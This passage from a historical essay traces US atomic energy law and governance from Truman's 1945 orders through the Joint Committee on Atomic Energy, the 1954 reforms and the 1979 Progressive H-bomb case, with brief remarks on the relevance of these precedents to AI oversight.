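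A president could keep the government's own bombs, plants and ore stocks in government hands without asking Congress, as long as there was money to guard them. He could also act on public land. On 13 September 1945 Truman withdrew the parts that contained radioactive minerals, so that prospectors could no longer claim them. The following March he replaced that order with one that reserved only the minerals, and the 1946 Act put a similar reservation into law. Neither order affected uranium under private land.

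It is less clear whether a president could have taken private uranium or a private laboratory by order. The best-known evidence comes from a later dispute about steel. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from stopping production. According to Black's (1952) opinion for the Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the owners argued that the order amounted to lawmaking, and the government replied that it was necessary to avert a national catastrophe. The Court held that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman this power.

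Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but gave a more flexible account of presidential power, which later courts have often followed. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* sets out the three situations he distinguished. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president acts in a "zone of twilight". His power is weakest when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Jackson wrote that courts should be cautious about any claim to a power "at once so conclusive and preclusive" (reprinted in the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*).

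Under this test, an order to seize private uranium would have been most likely to be upheld in 1945, while the wartime statutes lasted. Once they expired, the order would have fallen into the zone of twilight, because no act of Congress dealt with atomic energy. The 1946 Act clearly authorized the government to take uranium, but it also restricted the president, who would have violated it by allowing the electricity company to own its reactor.

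*Youngstown* does not prove that the courts would have stopped an atomic energy order in 1945. The decision was nearly seven years away, and recent practice favored presidential seizure. Roosevelt had seized an aircraft factory in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, and Jackson, then Attorney General, had defended the seizure. The steel case also depended partly on what Congress had already done. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* points out that Truman could have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to order the strikers back to work for eighty days. While writing that law, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants. In 1945, Congress had made no such decision about uranium.

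The justices were also divided, six to three. The opinions on FindLaw show that Chief Justice Vinson and Justices Reed and Minton dissented, and that each justice in the majority wrote separately. Judges might also have allowed a president more freedom with plutonium than with steel, since he commands the armed forces and plutonium had one obvious military use. A president who relied on an order would at least have faced years of litigation, and every company with uranium to sell would have had a reason to sue.

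A president also had some, but not all, of the power over patents that the Act provided. Since 1910 a statute had let the government use a patented invention and left the owner to sue for payment, so a president could keep patents from stopping the bomb plants. But he could not cancel a patent or license it to the owner's competitors, and section 11 of the Act provides for both.

A president could create an agency by order, as Roosevelt did with the Office of Scientific Research and Development in 1941. But in 1944 Senator Richard Russell, who later sat on the Special Committee, added a clause to an appropriations act that barred such agencies from spending money after their first year unless Congress had specifically provided for it. An order could promise commissioners five-year terms and protect them from dismissal, but the next president could remove those protections by canceling the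 order.

Only Congress can appropriate money. Section 19 of the 1946 Act authorised "such sums as may be necessary" but did not appropriate them, so Congress still had to vote on the amount each year. The section did make funding steadier by giving the Commission four more years to spend money it had committed by contract. A separate law let Truman move $506 million out of the War Department's accounts for the Manhattan Project. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, $5 million went to the FBI and the rest to the Commission, which immediately needed about $264 million of its share for existing contracts and other obligations.

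A later president could have revoked any of these orders at once, but would have needed Congress to repeal the Act. Congress could still change the Act, and predicted in section 1 that it would have to. The Act also limited a president's power over institutions much more than his power over weapons policy. A new president could not abolish the Commission or sell its plants to General Electric, but he could stop bomb production by withholding his yearly consent, and he could transfer every bomb to the Army.

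### Sixteen months under the Army

For about sixteen months, from the Japanese surrender to the end of 1946, the Army ran the atomic energy program without a statute designed for the purpose. This period gives some idea of what executive action could achieve in peacetime, although the wartime contracting powers, still in force, made the Army's job easier.

Groves at first expected to hand over the project soon. According to a history by the Department of Energy, his policy was to "hold the line" by keeping the plants and their staff together and closing only what was inefficient. Gosling records that in September 1945 Groves shut one of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge and put part of another on standby. By early 1946 Groves realised that Congress might take much longer than he had expected, and he began to plan further ahead, although this would limit the choices of a future commission.

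He extended most of the main operating contracts to mid-1947. When the chemical company DuPont insisted on leaving Hanford, he persuaded General Electric to replace it, under a contract that also had General Electric build and run a government-owned laboratory near its headquarters in Schenectady, New York, where it could work on atomic power. In April 1946 the University of Chicago agreed to run the Argonne National Laboratory, and in July nine universities in the north-east joined to operate another at Brookhaven on Long Island. That summer the project also began to distribute radioactive isotopes to qualified institutions, and in July, before Truman had signed the Act, the armed forces tested two bombs on ships at Bikini in the Pacific. None of this required a new law, because the government used its own property and made contracts with people who were willing to sign them.

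The Army could not settle what the laboratories were for. Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer, took over Los Alamos from Oppenheimer in October 1945, but agreed to serve for only six months or until Congress passed a law. The Manhattan District's history of the laboratory records that one of its most senior members wanted it to close and become a monument. Others wanted it to do only peaceful research, and still others thought it should keep designing weapons. Bradbury planned for weapons work at the existing site with about a third of the wartime staff. Groves approved the first permanent housing there only in the spring of 1946, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*.

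By then many of the most experienced people had left. All eight leaders of the laboratory's wartime technical divisions, including Fermi and the theorist Hans Bethe, departed between 1 November 1945 and 8 February 1946. The laboratory also had to replace about 1,600 enlisted men as the Army discharged them. The Manhattan District's history describes technical work in the first months of peace as practically at a standstill. In May 1946 Bradbury announced that from September the laboratory would no longer pay the travel costs of people who left, and the undecided soon made up their minds.

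The losses affected the weapons. The Department of Energy reports that the Army concluded Los Alamos could no longer keep the plutonium bomb, the more complex of the two wartime designs, ready for war. For the time being it concentrated on the Hiroshima type, which wasted uranium-235. At Hanford the graphite in all three reactors was swelling and bending the tubes that held the fuel. In March 1946 the Army put one reactor on standby and ran the other two at much lower power. It especially wanted to preserve the supply of polonium, which started the chain reaction in the plutonium bomb. Half of any polonium decays in 138 days, so without fresh supplies the existing bombs would have become useless within months.

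The long debate in Congress caused only part of this, since the graphite would have swollen under any law. Universities and companies were offering scientists better salaries, most of the soldiers wanted to go home, and a severe water shortage at Los Alamos that winter drove out people who already disliked living under Army management. But the Manhattan District's history also lists the laboratory's uncertain future among the reasons for leaving, and Truman had warned Congress of this in October 1945. A law passed that autumn would have removed some of the uncertainty, though the May–Johnson bill might have driven out other scientists who objected to its controls.

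### The transfer of December 1946

The Army stayed in charge for five months after the Act became law. Truman named the five commissioners on 28 October 1946, and they needed time to give up their other jobs, as the Act required. They held their first formal meeting on 13 November and spent about two weeks visiting the main sites. Patterson agreed that the Army would carry on in the meantime but urged the commissioners to take over as soon as possible.

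Section 9 of the Act directed the president to transfer the property, and Truman did so in *Executive Order 9816* (Truman Library), which took effect at midnight on 31 December and cites the Act among its sources of authority. Everything the Manhattan District owned or controlled went to the Atomic Energy Commission unless the Secretary of War asked to keep a particular item. If the Commission objected, Truman would decide. The civilian employees moved to the Commission, and the officers stayed on loan. The Commission counted more than 5,000 people working directly for the district at the time, and more than 50,000 working for its contractors, less than half the number at the wartime peak.

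The Commission continued to rely on wartime authority at first. Truman's order let it use the Army's special contracting powers for the contracts it had inherited. The commissioners told Congress in January that the Manhattan District had operated largely on "the wartime powers of the President", and that they were reviewing its arrangements to fit them to peacetime. On 21 February, Truman used the First War Powers Act again in *Executive Order 9829* (1947) to give the Commission powers that the Secretary of War had held under a 1942 order. Gosling notes that the Manhattan District was not formally abolished until 15 August 1947.

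## How the Act worked in practice, 1947 to 1977

When the Commission took over the plants on 1 January 1947, the Senate had not confirmed any of its five members. Truman had appointed them while Congress was in recess, and they ran the programme for three months without knowing whether they would keep their jobs.

### Lilienthal's confirmation

Truman nominated David Lilienthal as chairman. Lilienthal was a lawyer who had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The Republicans had won control of Congress in November, and Bourke Hickenlooper now chaired the Joint Committee, whose nine senators considered the nominations. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the second volume of the Commission's official history, describes hearings that soon had little to do with atomic energy. Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee, who did not sit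 on the committee, had tried to control jobs at the TVA a decade earlier, and Lilienthal had stopped him. McKellar now accused Lilienthal of sheltering communists at the TVA and asked where in Austria-Hungary his parents came from.

Senator Robert Taft, who led the Republicans on policy, thought Lilienthal was a "typical power-hungry bureaucrat" and soft on communism. Other Republicans disliked the TVA as an experiment in public ownership. Vandenberg replied that the Senate had already voted to make atomic energy a government monopoly, so Lilienthal could hardly endanger private enterprise by running it. He also feared that scientists would leave the programme if the Senate rejected Lilienthal.

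Some senators used the nomination to reopen the argument about the armed forces' role. Millikin asked whether members of the Military Liaison Committee attended every meeting of the Commission. Vandenberg said it would not be satisfactory if that committee or the Joint Committee met "a single closed door", though he softened this the next day. During the floor debate Homer Capehart of Indiana suggested returning the whole enterprise to the Army. Taft was receptive and observed that the Army had had to finish the Panama Canal after civilians failed.

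The Act's security rules gave the opponents material. Hickenlooper asked for the FBI's reports on senior staff and found unproven remarks about "associations" with communists, which troubled several senators. On the weekend before the committee voted, the FBI sent Lilienthal a much more alarming file on Oppenheimer, who now chaired the Commission's scientific advisers. The commissioners were discussing it in private while the senators voted. Hewlett and Duncan think Lilienthal feared that any mention of it would revive the hysteria.

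The committee backed him by eight votes to one on 10 March, after what TIME's *The Congress 8 to 1* described as six weeks of acrimonious hearings. On 3 April the full Senate voted 52 to 38 against sending all the nominations back and having the FBI investigate the commissioners, which would have left the Commission without confirmed leaders for longer. The Senate confirmed the commissioners six days later, and civilian control survived.

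### Who held the bombs

Section 6 left the weapons with the Commission unless the president ordered otherwise. In the spring of 1948, as the Soviet Union began to obstruct traffic into Berlin, the armed services asked Truman to order the weapons transferred to them.

Major General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the services' joint atomic weapons unit, argued that in an emergency every bomb in a war plan had to be under a single military command. He also thought a weapon was reliable only if the people who would use it had taken it apart, repaired it and put it together themselves. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered that tests in the Pacific that spring had made almost every component of the existing bombs obsolete, so the laboratory would have to call many of them back for rebuilding. Inspecting stored weapons also taught its scientists how to improve them. He thought the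 bombs' availability in a crisis depended on good procedures agreed in advance. The Commission told James Forrestal, now Secretary of Defense, that a message from the president could reach the New Mexico base in thirty minutes.

The Commission's scientific advisers suggested giving the military part of the stockpile. Neither the Commission nor the military wanted this, because both saw custody as a matter of principle. On 21 July, four weeks into the full blockade of Berlin, they took the dispute to Truman. The chairman of the Military Liaison Committee read a long memorandum aloud while Truman squirmed in his chair. Lilienthal spoke informally and concentrated on civilian control, which he knew mattered to Truman. Two days later Truman told Forrestal that the weapons would stay with the Commission, but that he could reconsider after the November election.

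A president had refused his military advisers during the worst crisis since the war, which is strong evidence that the civilian principle mattered in practice, although the Act did not require him to refuse. Civilian custody was also more limited than it sounded because, as Nichols pointed out, soldiers ran and guarded the new storage sites.

Truman made the first exception in April 1951, during the Korean War, when he transferred the nuclear parts of nine bombs to the Air Force. In 1952 he approved a formula that gave the services custody of weapons overseas and of some at home. Eisenhower transferred far more, and by the end of the 1950s the services held most of the stockpile. By then engineers were sealing the nuclear material inside the bomb, so the Commission could no longer keep the core while the Air Force kept the casing. Lyndon Johnson transferred the remaining finished weapons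 in 1967. None of these transfers required an amendment to the Act, because Congress had left the choice to the president in 1946.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, though nobody yet knew how to make it work. The heat of a fission bomb would fuse heavy forms of hydrogen, and in theory the designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding fuel.

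Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, could not get his colleagues to take up the idea of the Super, so over lunch on 5 October he described it to Admiral Sidney Souers, the secretary of the National Security Council. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super, although a group at Los Alamos had been working on the theory for two years. Truman told him that Strauss should force the issue quickly. A few days later the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez flew from California to promote the weapon and had lunch with McMahon, who was chairman of the Joint Committee again.

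McMahon needed little persuading, because he believed that the country could never have enough atomic bombs. His staff director, William Borden, had already proposed a hydrogen bomb carried by a nuclear-powered aeroplane. Yet the committee still did not know how many bombs the country had, and Borden asked again for the figure in his report. The Commission considered it so secret that it had left the numbers blank in an April 1947 memorandum, and Lilienthal told them to Truman in person.

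The Commission asked for advice on the hydrogen bomb from its General Advisory Committee of nine civilian scientists and engineers, eight of whom met from 28 to 30 October 1949. They heard from physicists, a State Department adviser and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the weapon's main advantage would be psychological. The advisers gave it a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight opposed an all-out effort to build it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally as "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi also condemned it on ethical grounds, but proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

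Three of the five commissioners also advised against a crash programme. Truman then asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor, to advise him. The Joint Chiefs and McMahon pressed hard for the weapon. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met with Truman for about seven minutes, and Lilienthal explained his doubts. Truman announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

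The public had learned of the question by accident. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, complained on television that scientists could not keep secrets, and in doing so mentioned that American scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. The *Washington Post* reported the remark two weeks later, and newspapers argued about the bomb until the decision. But their readers did not know that the government's scientific advisers had unanimously opposed an all-out effort, and the advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s. Those who knew why the design might fail could not explain it without disclosing restricted data.

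Truman had not violated the Act. Section 6 required his consent for making weapons, and section 15 required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee informed, but neither section required a public hearing or a vote. Section 7 required a report to Congress and a ninety-day wait only for non-military uses, such as a power station, so neither requirement applied to a weapon that could destroy a large city. Congress could have refused funding later, but the members who knew most about the subject were urging Truman to go ahead.

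Truman would probably have decided the same way after an open debate. Polls that winter found that most Americans wanted the weapon, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own. But a debate would have let people consider the advisers' alternative of relying on a larger stock of fission bombs while trying to prevent the new weapon altogether.

### The Joint Committee

The Joint Committee became one of the Act's most important creations, although Congress had barely discussed it in 1946. It had exclusive jurisdiction over atomic energy bills from either chamber, and section 15 let it issue subpoenas, hire its own experts and use the staff of the agencies it oversaw. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes it as the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to report legislation. It employed about twenty people at a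 time when a new law limited most committees to ten.

The Joint Committee's eighteen members sent identical reports to the House and the Senate, so the two chambers seldom disagreed. From 1958 to 1977, only four of the annual bills authorising the Commission's work needed a conference to reconcile the chambers' versions, and the Joint Committee supplied the conferees for those. A member of Congress who disliked a bill therefore had no rival version from the other chamber to support.

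The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was fairly passive for its first three years. In the first hearings, Vandenberg had hoped that members "would never know any of the atomic secrets". The committee became much more assertive during the hydrogen bomb debate. From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit proposed exchanges of restricted data with other countries to the committee and wait thirty days before proceeding. A waiting period later applied to some power contracts as well. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department, as well as the Commission, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

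The committee defended that right stubbornly. Strauss, who chaired the Commission from 1953 to 1958, withheld some information because he regarded it as confidential advice to Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson fought him over it for years. Before approving Strauss's successor, John McCone, the committee made him promise to accept its view of how to run the Commission. McCone later sided with the committee against the president's budget.

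Harold Green, a former Commission lawyer, and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal called this arrangement "the integration of powers" in *Government of the atom* (1963), the standard study of it. The committee often took part in decisions before the executive had made them, so it was helping to run the programme it was supposed to oversee. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission.

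Critics charged that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had become a promoter of nuclear technology. Green and Rosenthal, in an earlier version of their study that the Congressional Research Service quotes, thought the committee's essence was a "positive sense of mission". Members wanted more bombs, nuclear submarines and power stations, and they usually asked whether the Commission was moving fast enough. Senator Stuart Symington joined in 1971 and was shocked by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine programme. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

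The Joint Committee's closed sessions kept even basic information from other members of Congress. Senator Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the services had or where they kept them. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee. Without such information, ordinary members had little hope of challenging the committee's advice, and most did not try.

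The committee's defenders credited it with pushing for the hydrogen bomb, saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and starting most of the civilian power programme. They could also argue that no other committee had ever obtained so much from the executive or learned of so many decisions early enough to change them. Green and Rosenthal believed that with ordinary committees the country would have spent much less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. This counts in the committee's favour only for those who think the country should have spent more.

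The 9/11 Commission suggested the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing intelligence, and people have since proposed something similar for AI. Congress did not adopt the commission's suggestion in 2004. The committee would also have been hard to copy in full, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not cancel executive actions by resolution without sending the measure to the president. That ruling removed the threat of cancellation that had backed many of the waiting periods.

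### Britain and the Quebec Agreement

Congress had written the ban on exchanging industrial information without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. He and Winston Churchill had agreed at Quebec in August 1943 that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. They also set up a joint committee to manage the work. In November 1945 Truman signed a short statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers promising "full and effective cooperation", but neither this statement nor the Quebec agreement went to the Senate.

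The Act made those promises almost worthless. Under section 8 as enacted, an international arrangement overrode conflicting parts of the Act only if it was made after the Act became law and either the Senate had approved it as a treaty or Congress had approved it as an agreement. The Quebec Agreement predated the Act and had neither form of approval. Britain had relied on a president's promise, which the government could not keep once his successor signed the Act.

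Even senior officials disagreed about what the United States had promised Britain. At the White House on 16 April 1947, Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, said that no agreement on exchange existed. Patterson corrected him, saying that most of the Quebec Agreement was still in force but that the Act blocked the exchange of technical information. Hewlett and Duncan record that Truman was certain Churchill had told him the agreement ended with the war, and that Forrestal thought American loans had cancelled any obligation to the British. Lilienthal worried that telling the Senate would become harder the longer the government waited.

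The following month, Acheson told the Joint Committee that Britain could veto American use of the bomb. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were appalled and insisted that the government get rid of the veto. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and let the United States take all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years. In return it received a limited exchange of information, which never grew into the partnership it wanted. Talks on a wider agreement collapsed after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950.

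Churchill showed McMahon the Quebec text in Washington in January 1952, and later reported McMahon as saying that there would have been no McMahon Act if he had seen it in time. This account needs some caution, because Churchill was blaming the Labour government for having kept quiet, and McMahon belonged to the committee that Acheson had briefed in 1947. Congress would surely still have created a commission. But the House vote against industrial exchange had been so close that knowing of a formal commitment to an ally could easily have reversed it. The administration was retreating from that commitment anyway. In April 1946, more than three months before he signed the Act, Truman had refused to help Britain build its own plants.

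Britain passed its own law that autumn, much faster than the United States had. The House of Commons first debated the Atomic Energy Bill on 8 October 1946, and it became law on 6 November. It gave one minister, the Minister of Supply, the duty to develop atomic energy and the power to inspect, license and acquire materials. It also made it a crime to disclose information about atomic plants without his consent. It created neither an independent commission nor a special committee of Parliament. A government with a large majority could pass such a bill without the bargaining that had reshaped McMahon's.

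Two months later, on 8 January 1947, Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided to build a British bomb without telling the full Cabinet. The group left out the ministers for finance and trade, who had objected the previous October to the cost of an enrichment plant. Parliament heard in May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned in reply to a question that Britain was developing atomic weapons, and few members took notice. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised by how much Attlee had spent without telling Parliament.

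The American hydrogen bomb decision was secretive, but less so than decisions of this kind in Britain. Truman received written dissent from the scientists on the General Advisory Committee and from a majority of the Commission, the eighteen members of Congress on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could follow the argument, and he announced his decision at once. The Act partly explains the difference, because it had created all three bodies, but British governments of either party could also keep defence decisions from Parliament more easily than any president could keep them from Congress.

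### Private reactors, allied secrets and private fuel

Congress had written in section 1 that the law would need "revision from time to time", and in 1954 it replaced most of the text. By then the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and had tested a thermonuclear device, so the American monopoly that the 1946 Act protected had ended. Electricity companies wanted to own reactors. Eisenhower had promised the United Nations in December 1953 that the United States would share peaceful atomic technology, and the old law barred much of what he had offered. Officials also feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to sell power stations abroad.

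The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let a company own a reactor if the Commission licensed it. The government still owned the fuel and any plutonium the reactor made, and leased the fuel to the operator. The new law dropped the report to Congress and the ninety-day wait. The longest fight was over whether the government should build power stations and sell the electricity itself. Supporters of public power held up the Senate for almost two weeks in July but lost on the main point.

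Companies built reactors more slowly than the Joint Committee had hoped, partly because no insurer would cover a serious accident. In 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money for damage beyond what private insurance would pay. The Commission was responsible both for encouraging the industry and for judging whether its reactors were safe. This had seemed sensible in 1954, because almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the Commission or its contractors.

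The United States resumed exchanging nuclear weapons information with Britain in 1958, when Britain could already build its own bombs. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957, so the effect of American secrecy was mostly to make an ally repeat expensive work. That waste looked dangerous after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Eisenhower asked for an amendment, and Congress allowed weapon designs to be shared with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, which in practice meant only Britain. The two governments signed an agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the amendment became law. Unlike the Quebec Agreement, it had a basis in statute, and Congress had seen its terms.

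Private ownership of fuel followed in 1964. Scarcity had been a main reason for the monopoly of 1946, but the enrichment plants had since produced so much uranium-235 for weapons that President Johnson cut production that January. Utilities had also begun to order large reactors on commercial terms, and if the government went on owning the fuel, it would have to finance a growing stock of uranium for a profitable industry. The new law let companies own enriched uranium and plutonium under licence and required them to buy their fuel after a transition that ended in 1973.

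### The end of the Commission and the Joint Committee

By the early 1970s dozens of large reactors were operating or under construction, and more people were asking whether they were safe. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the Commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. Critics argued that an agency that wanted the industry to grow could not judge such doubts fairly. After the oil embargo of 1973, Congress had another reason to act, because it wanted one agency to research every kind of energy.

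Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the Atomic Energy Commission closed the following January. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, reactor research and the nuclear weapons programme, all of which passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. The weapons programme stayed in a civilian agency throughout, though by then the armed services held the finished bombs.

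The Joint Committee lasted a little longer. In 1974 the House gave another committee the right to review civilian nuclear energy, and some members of the Joint Committee had begun to doubt its earlier enthusiasm for nuclear energy. Environmentalists worried about radioactive waste, and others feared that exported reactors would help more countries make bombs. The Congressional Research Service quotes critics in both parties who thought the committee listened only to the nuclear lobby.

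In January 1977 House Democrats took away the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's power over legislation, and in August both chambers voted to abolish the committee. Its work went to several ordinary committees, which had other industries and voters to consider.

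## Restricted data: secrecy by statute, 1946 to 2026

The 1954 Act kept the secrecy rules from section 10 of the 1946 Act with few changes, and they stayed in force after Congress abolished the Commission and the Joint Committee. The Department of Energy inherited the power to release restricted data. In 1979 the government used these rules to stop a magazine from printing an article. Lawyers now ask whether the rules also apply to text that an AI model writes.

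### What counts as restricted data

Congress's 1946 definition of restricted data covered "all data" on weapons, making fissionable material, and producing power from it, regardless of who found the data, who paid for the work, or whether anyone had marked it secret. A professor with no government contract who worked out a new way to enrich uranium would have produced restricted data at once. Only the Commission could release data from the category, so a fact could stay restricted even after a newspaper had published it.

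Unlike restricted data, most official secrets fall under general rules that presidents have set by executive order since 1940. Under those rules, information is secret only if an official decides that it is. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, describes such information as "born in the open". The table compares restricted data with classification under the order that President Barack Obama issued in 2009.

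| | Classification by executive order | Restricted data |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | Anyone's, if it falls under one of the three subjects |
| What makes it secret | An official decides to classify it | The Act itself, from the moment the data exists |
| How it becomes public | An official releases it, or it comes out automatically after a set period, usually 25 years | The Department of Energy decides to release it, in some cases with the Department of Defense; there is no automatic date |
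| Who can change the rules | The president, by a new order | Congress, by amending the Act |

A president could have applied the executive-order rules to the Manhattan Project's staff and contractors without Congress, but no executive order could have bound a professor working independently outside the government.

Section 10 made disclosing restricted data a crime only if the person intended, or had reason to expect, harm to the United States or an advantage to a foreign country. Section 16 punished wilful violations of most other parts of the Act but expressly excluded the secrecy offences, so prosecutors could not use it to avoid proving intent or reason to expect such a result.

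That protection was weaker than it looked, because the foreign country did not have to be an enemy. Almost any useful result about reactors might have given Britain or France an advantage, so a cautious author could not easily rule out having reason to believe that it would.

The Commission's power to ask a court to stop a violation in advance covered the secrecy offences. An injunction suited the government better than a prosecution because a judge could grant one without a jury and before the information was disclosed. The government could also strengthen its case by writing to warn the author that an article would help foreign bomb-makers. The author could then hardly claim to have had no reason to believe it.

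### Whether Congress meant to cover private ideas

The phrases "born secret" and "born classified" do not appear in the Act. Officials and lawyers adopted them later, and the 1979 case made them widely known. It is less clear whether the senators of 1946 already had the idea.

The text supports a broad reading. "All data" has no exception for private work, and the disclosure offences apply to "whoever" holds the information, "lawfully or unlawfully". Congress certainly had independent inventors in mind when it wrote the reporting duty in section 11. The section also required the Commissioner of Patents to pass on relevant applications. Since Congress wanted to hear about private inventions within sixty days, it probably did not want their owners to publish them in the meantime.

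Other evidence suggests that the senators were thinking of spies. They took much of the wording of the offences from the Espionage Act, including the phrase about people "having possession of, access to, control over, or being entrusted with" documents. That wording fits a clerk who copies a blueprint better than a professor who has an idea, although the senators added "information" to the old list of papers and objects. They rewrote the section just after hearing secret testimony about the Canadian case, which involved stolen government documents and samples. In any case, the government had paid for nearly all American work on the subject by 1946, so a rule about "all data" would have covered little more than a rule about government data.

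Several people re-examined the record after the 1979 case. Richard Hewlett, the Commission's official historian, treated born classification mainly as a doctrine the Commission had developed in practice. Harold Green, the former Commission lawyer, gave more weight to the statute's words, which do not distinguish between public and private data. Mary Cheh, a law professor writing in 1980, doubted that Congress had deliberately chosen to control private ideas and warned against reading the Act that way. Alex Wellerstein, whose *Restricted Data* (2021) is a history of American nuclear secrecy, has written that officials came to take "all data" very literally over the years.

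Newman and Miller were closer to the drafting than any of them. Their 1948 book on the Act urged the Commission to publish detailed lists of what was not restricted, so that scientists would be free of "the intolerable fear that publication of every research finding is a violation". The passage suggests they thought the section protected more than the government's own papers, but it does not prove it, because many of the scientists they had in mind worked under government contracts. Congress probably chose words broad enough to cover private ideas without debating whether it should.

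The Commission did not always apply the doctrine in full. In notices issued in 1967 and 1972, it let private researchers work openly on most new ways of separating isotopes until a method showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities. The exceptions were gas centrifuges and gaseous diffusion, which already worked. In 2001 the Department of Energy declared that a laser enrichment process developed by an Australian company, Silex, contained restricted data. This is the only publicly known case in which the government has formally classified a private company's own technology in this way.

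### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to find out how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a former Air Force pilot with little scientific training and no security clearance. He read encyclopedias and government reports, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, and interviewed scientists and employees who knew he was a journalist. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy excluded voters from decisions about weapons but did not stop anyone from getting them. They called the article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It".

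The editors sent the draft to the Department of Energy in February 1979 and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of the article were restricted data and offered to help rewrite it, but the editors refused. On 8 March the government sued under the 1954 Act, which had kept the reason-to-believe offence and the power to seek injunctions. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order the next day and a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

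The government conceded that much of Morland's material came from public sources but, as Zhang and Henderson recount, said the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". By this argument, a writer could create a secret by correctly combining published facts. Cabinet members gave sworn statements about the harm that would follow if more countries built hydrogen bombs, and the physicist Hans Bethe supported the government's account of what the article revealed.

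The magazine relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that stop publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". *The Progressive*'s lawyers argued that the government could not meet that test for an article built from open sources, since any country able to build a hydrogen bomb could find them too.

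Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country to move faster. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those papers were history and the government had not convincingly explained how they would cause serious harm. He also noted that Congress had passed no law authorising an injunction against the newspapers that held them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did authorise one. In 1971 the president's authority alone had not been enough to win an injunction, and some of the justices had stressed the missing statute, for much the same reason that Jackson had looked to Congress in the steel case.

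Judge Warren wrote that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Weighing the risks this way favours the government in almost any case about nuclear weapons, however small the chance that the article would matter. Zhang and Henderson also point out that Warren barely examined what the editors intended. Once he had found that the information could do harm, he more or less assumed that they had reason to believe it would. On that reading, the element meant to protect innocent authors gives them very little protection.

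The government's case then weakened. Scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, argued that the main ideas were already public. In May a researcher working with the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos that contained more technical detail than Morland's article. The government answered that someone had declassified the report by mistake, and in June Warren refused to lift the injunction. The magazine's lawyers had obtained clearances to read the secret filings, but they could not discuss them with their clients.

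The magazine appealed, and three judges heard the case in Chicago on 13 September. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected material on nuclear weapons, had sent a long letter about the bomb's design to Senator Charles Percy, with copies to newspapers. The *Press Connection*, a small Madison daily, printed it on 16 September. The government asked to drop the case the next day and prosecuted no one. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue, and later some corrections.

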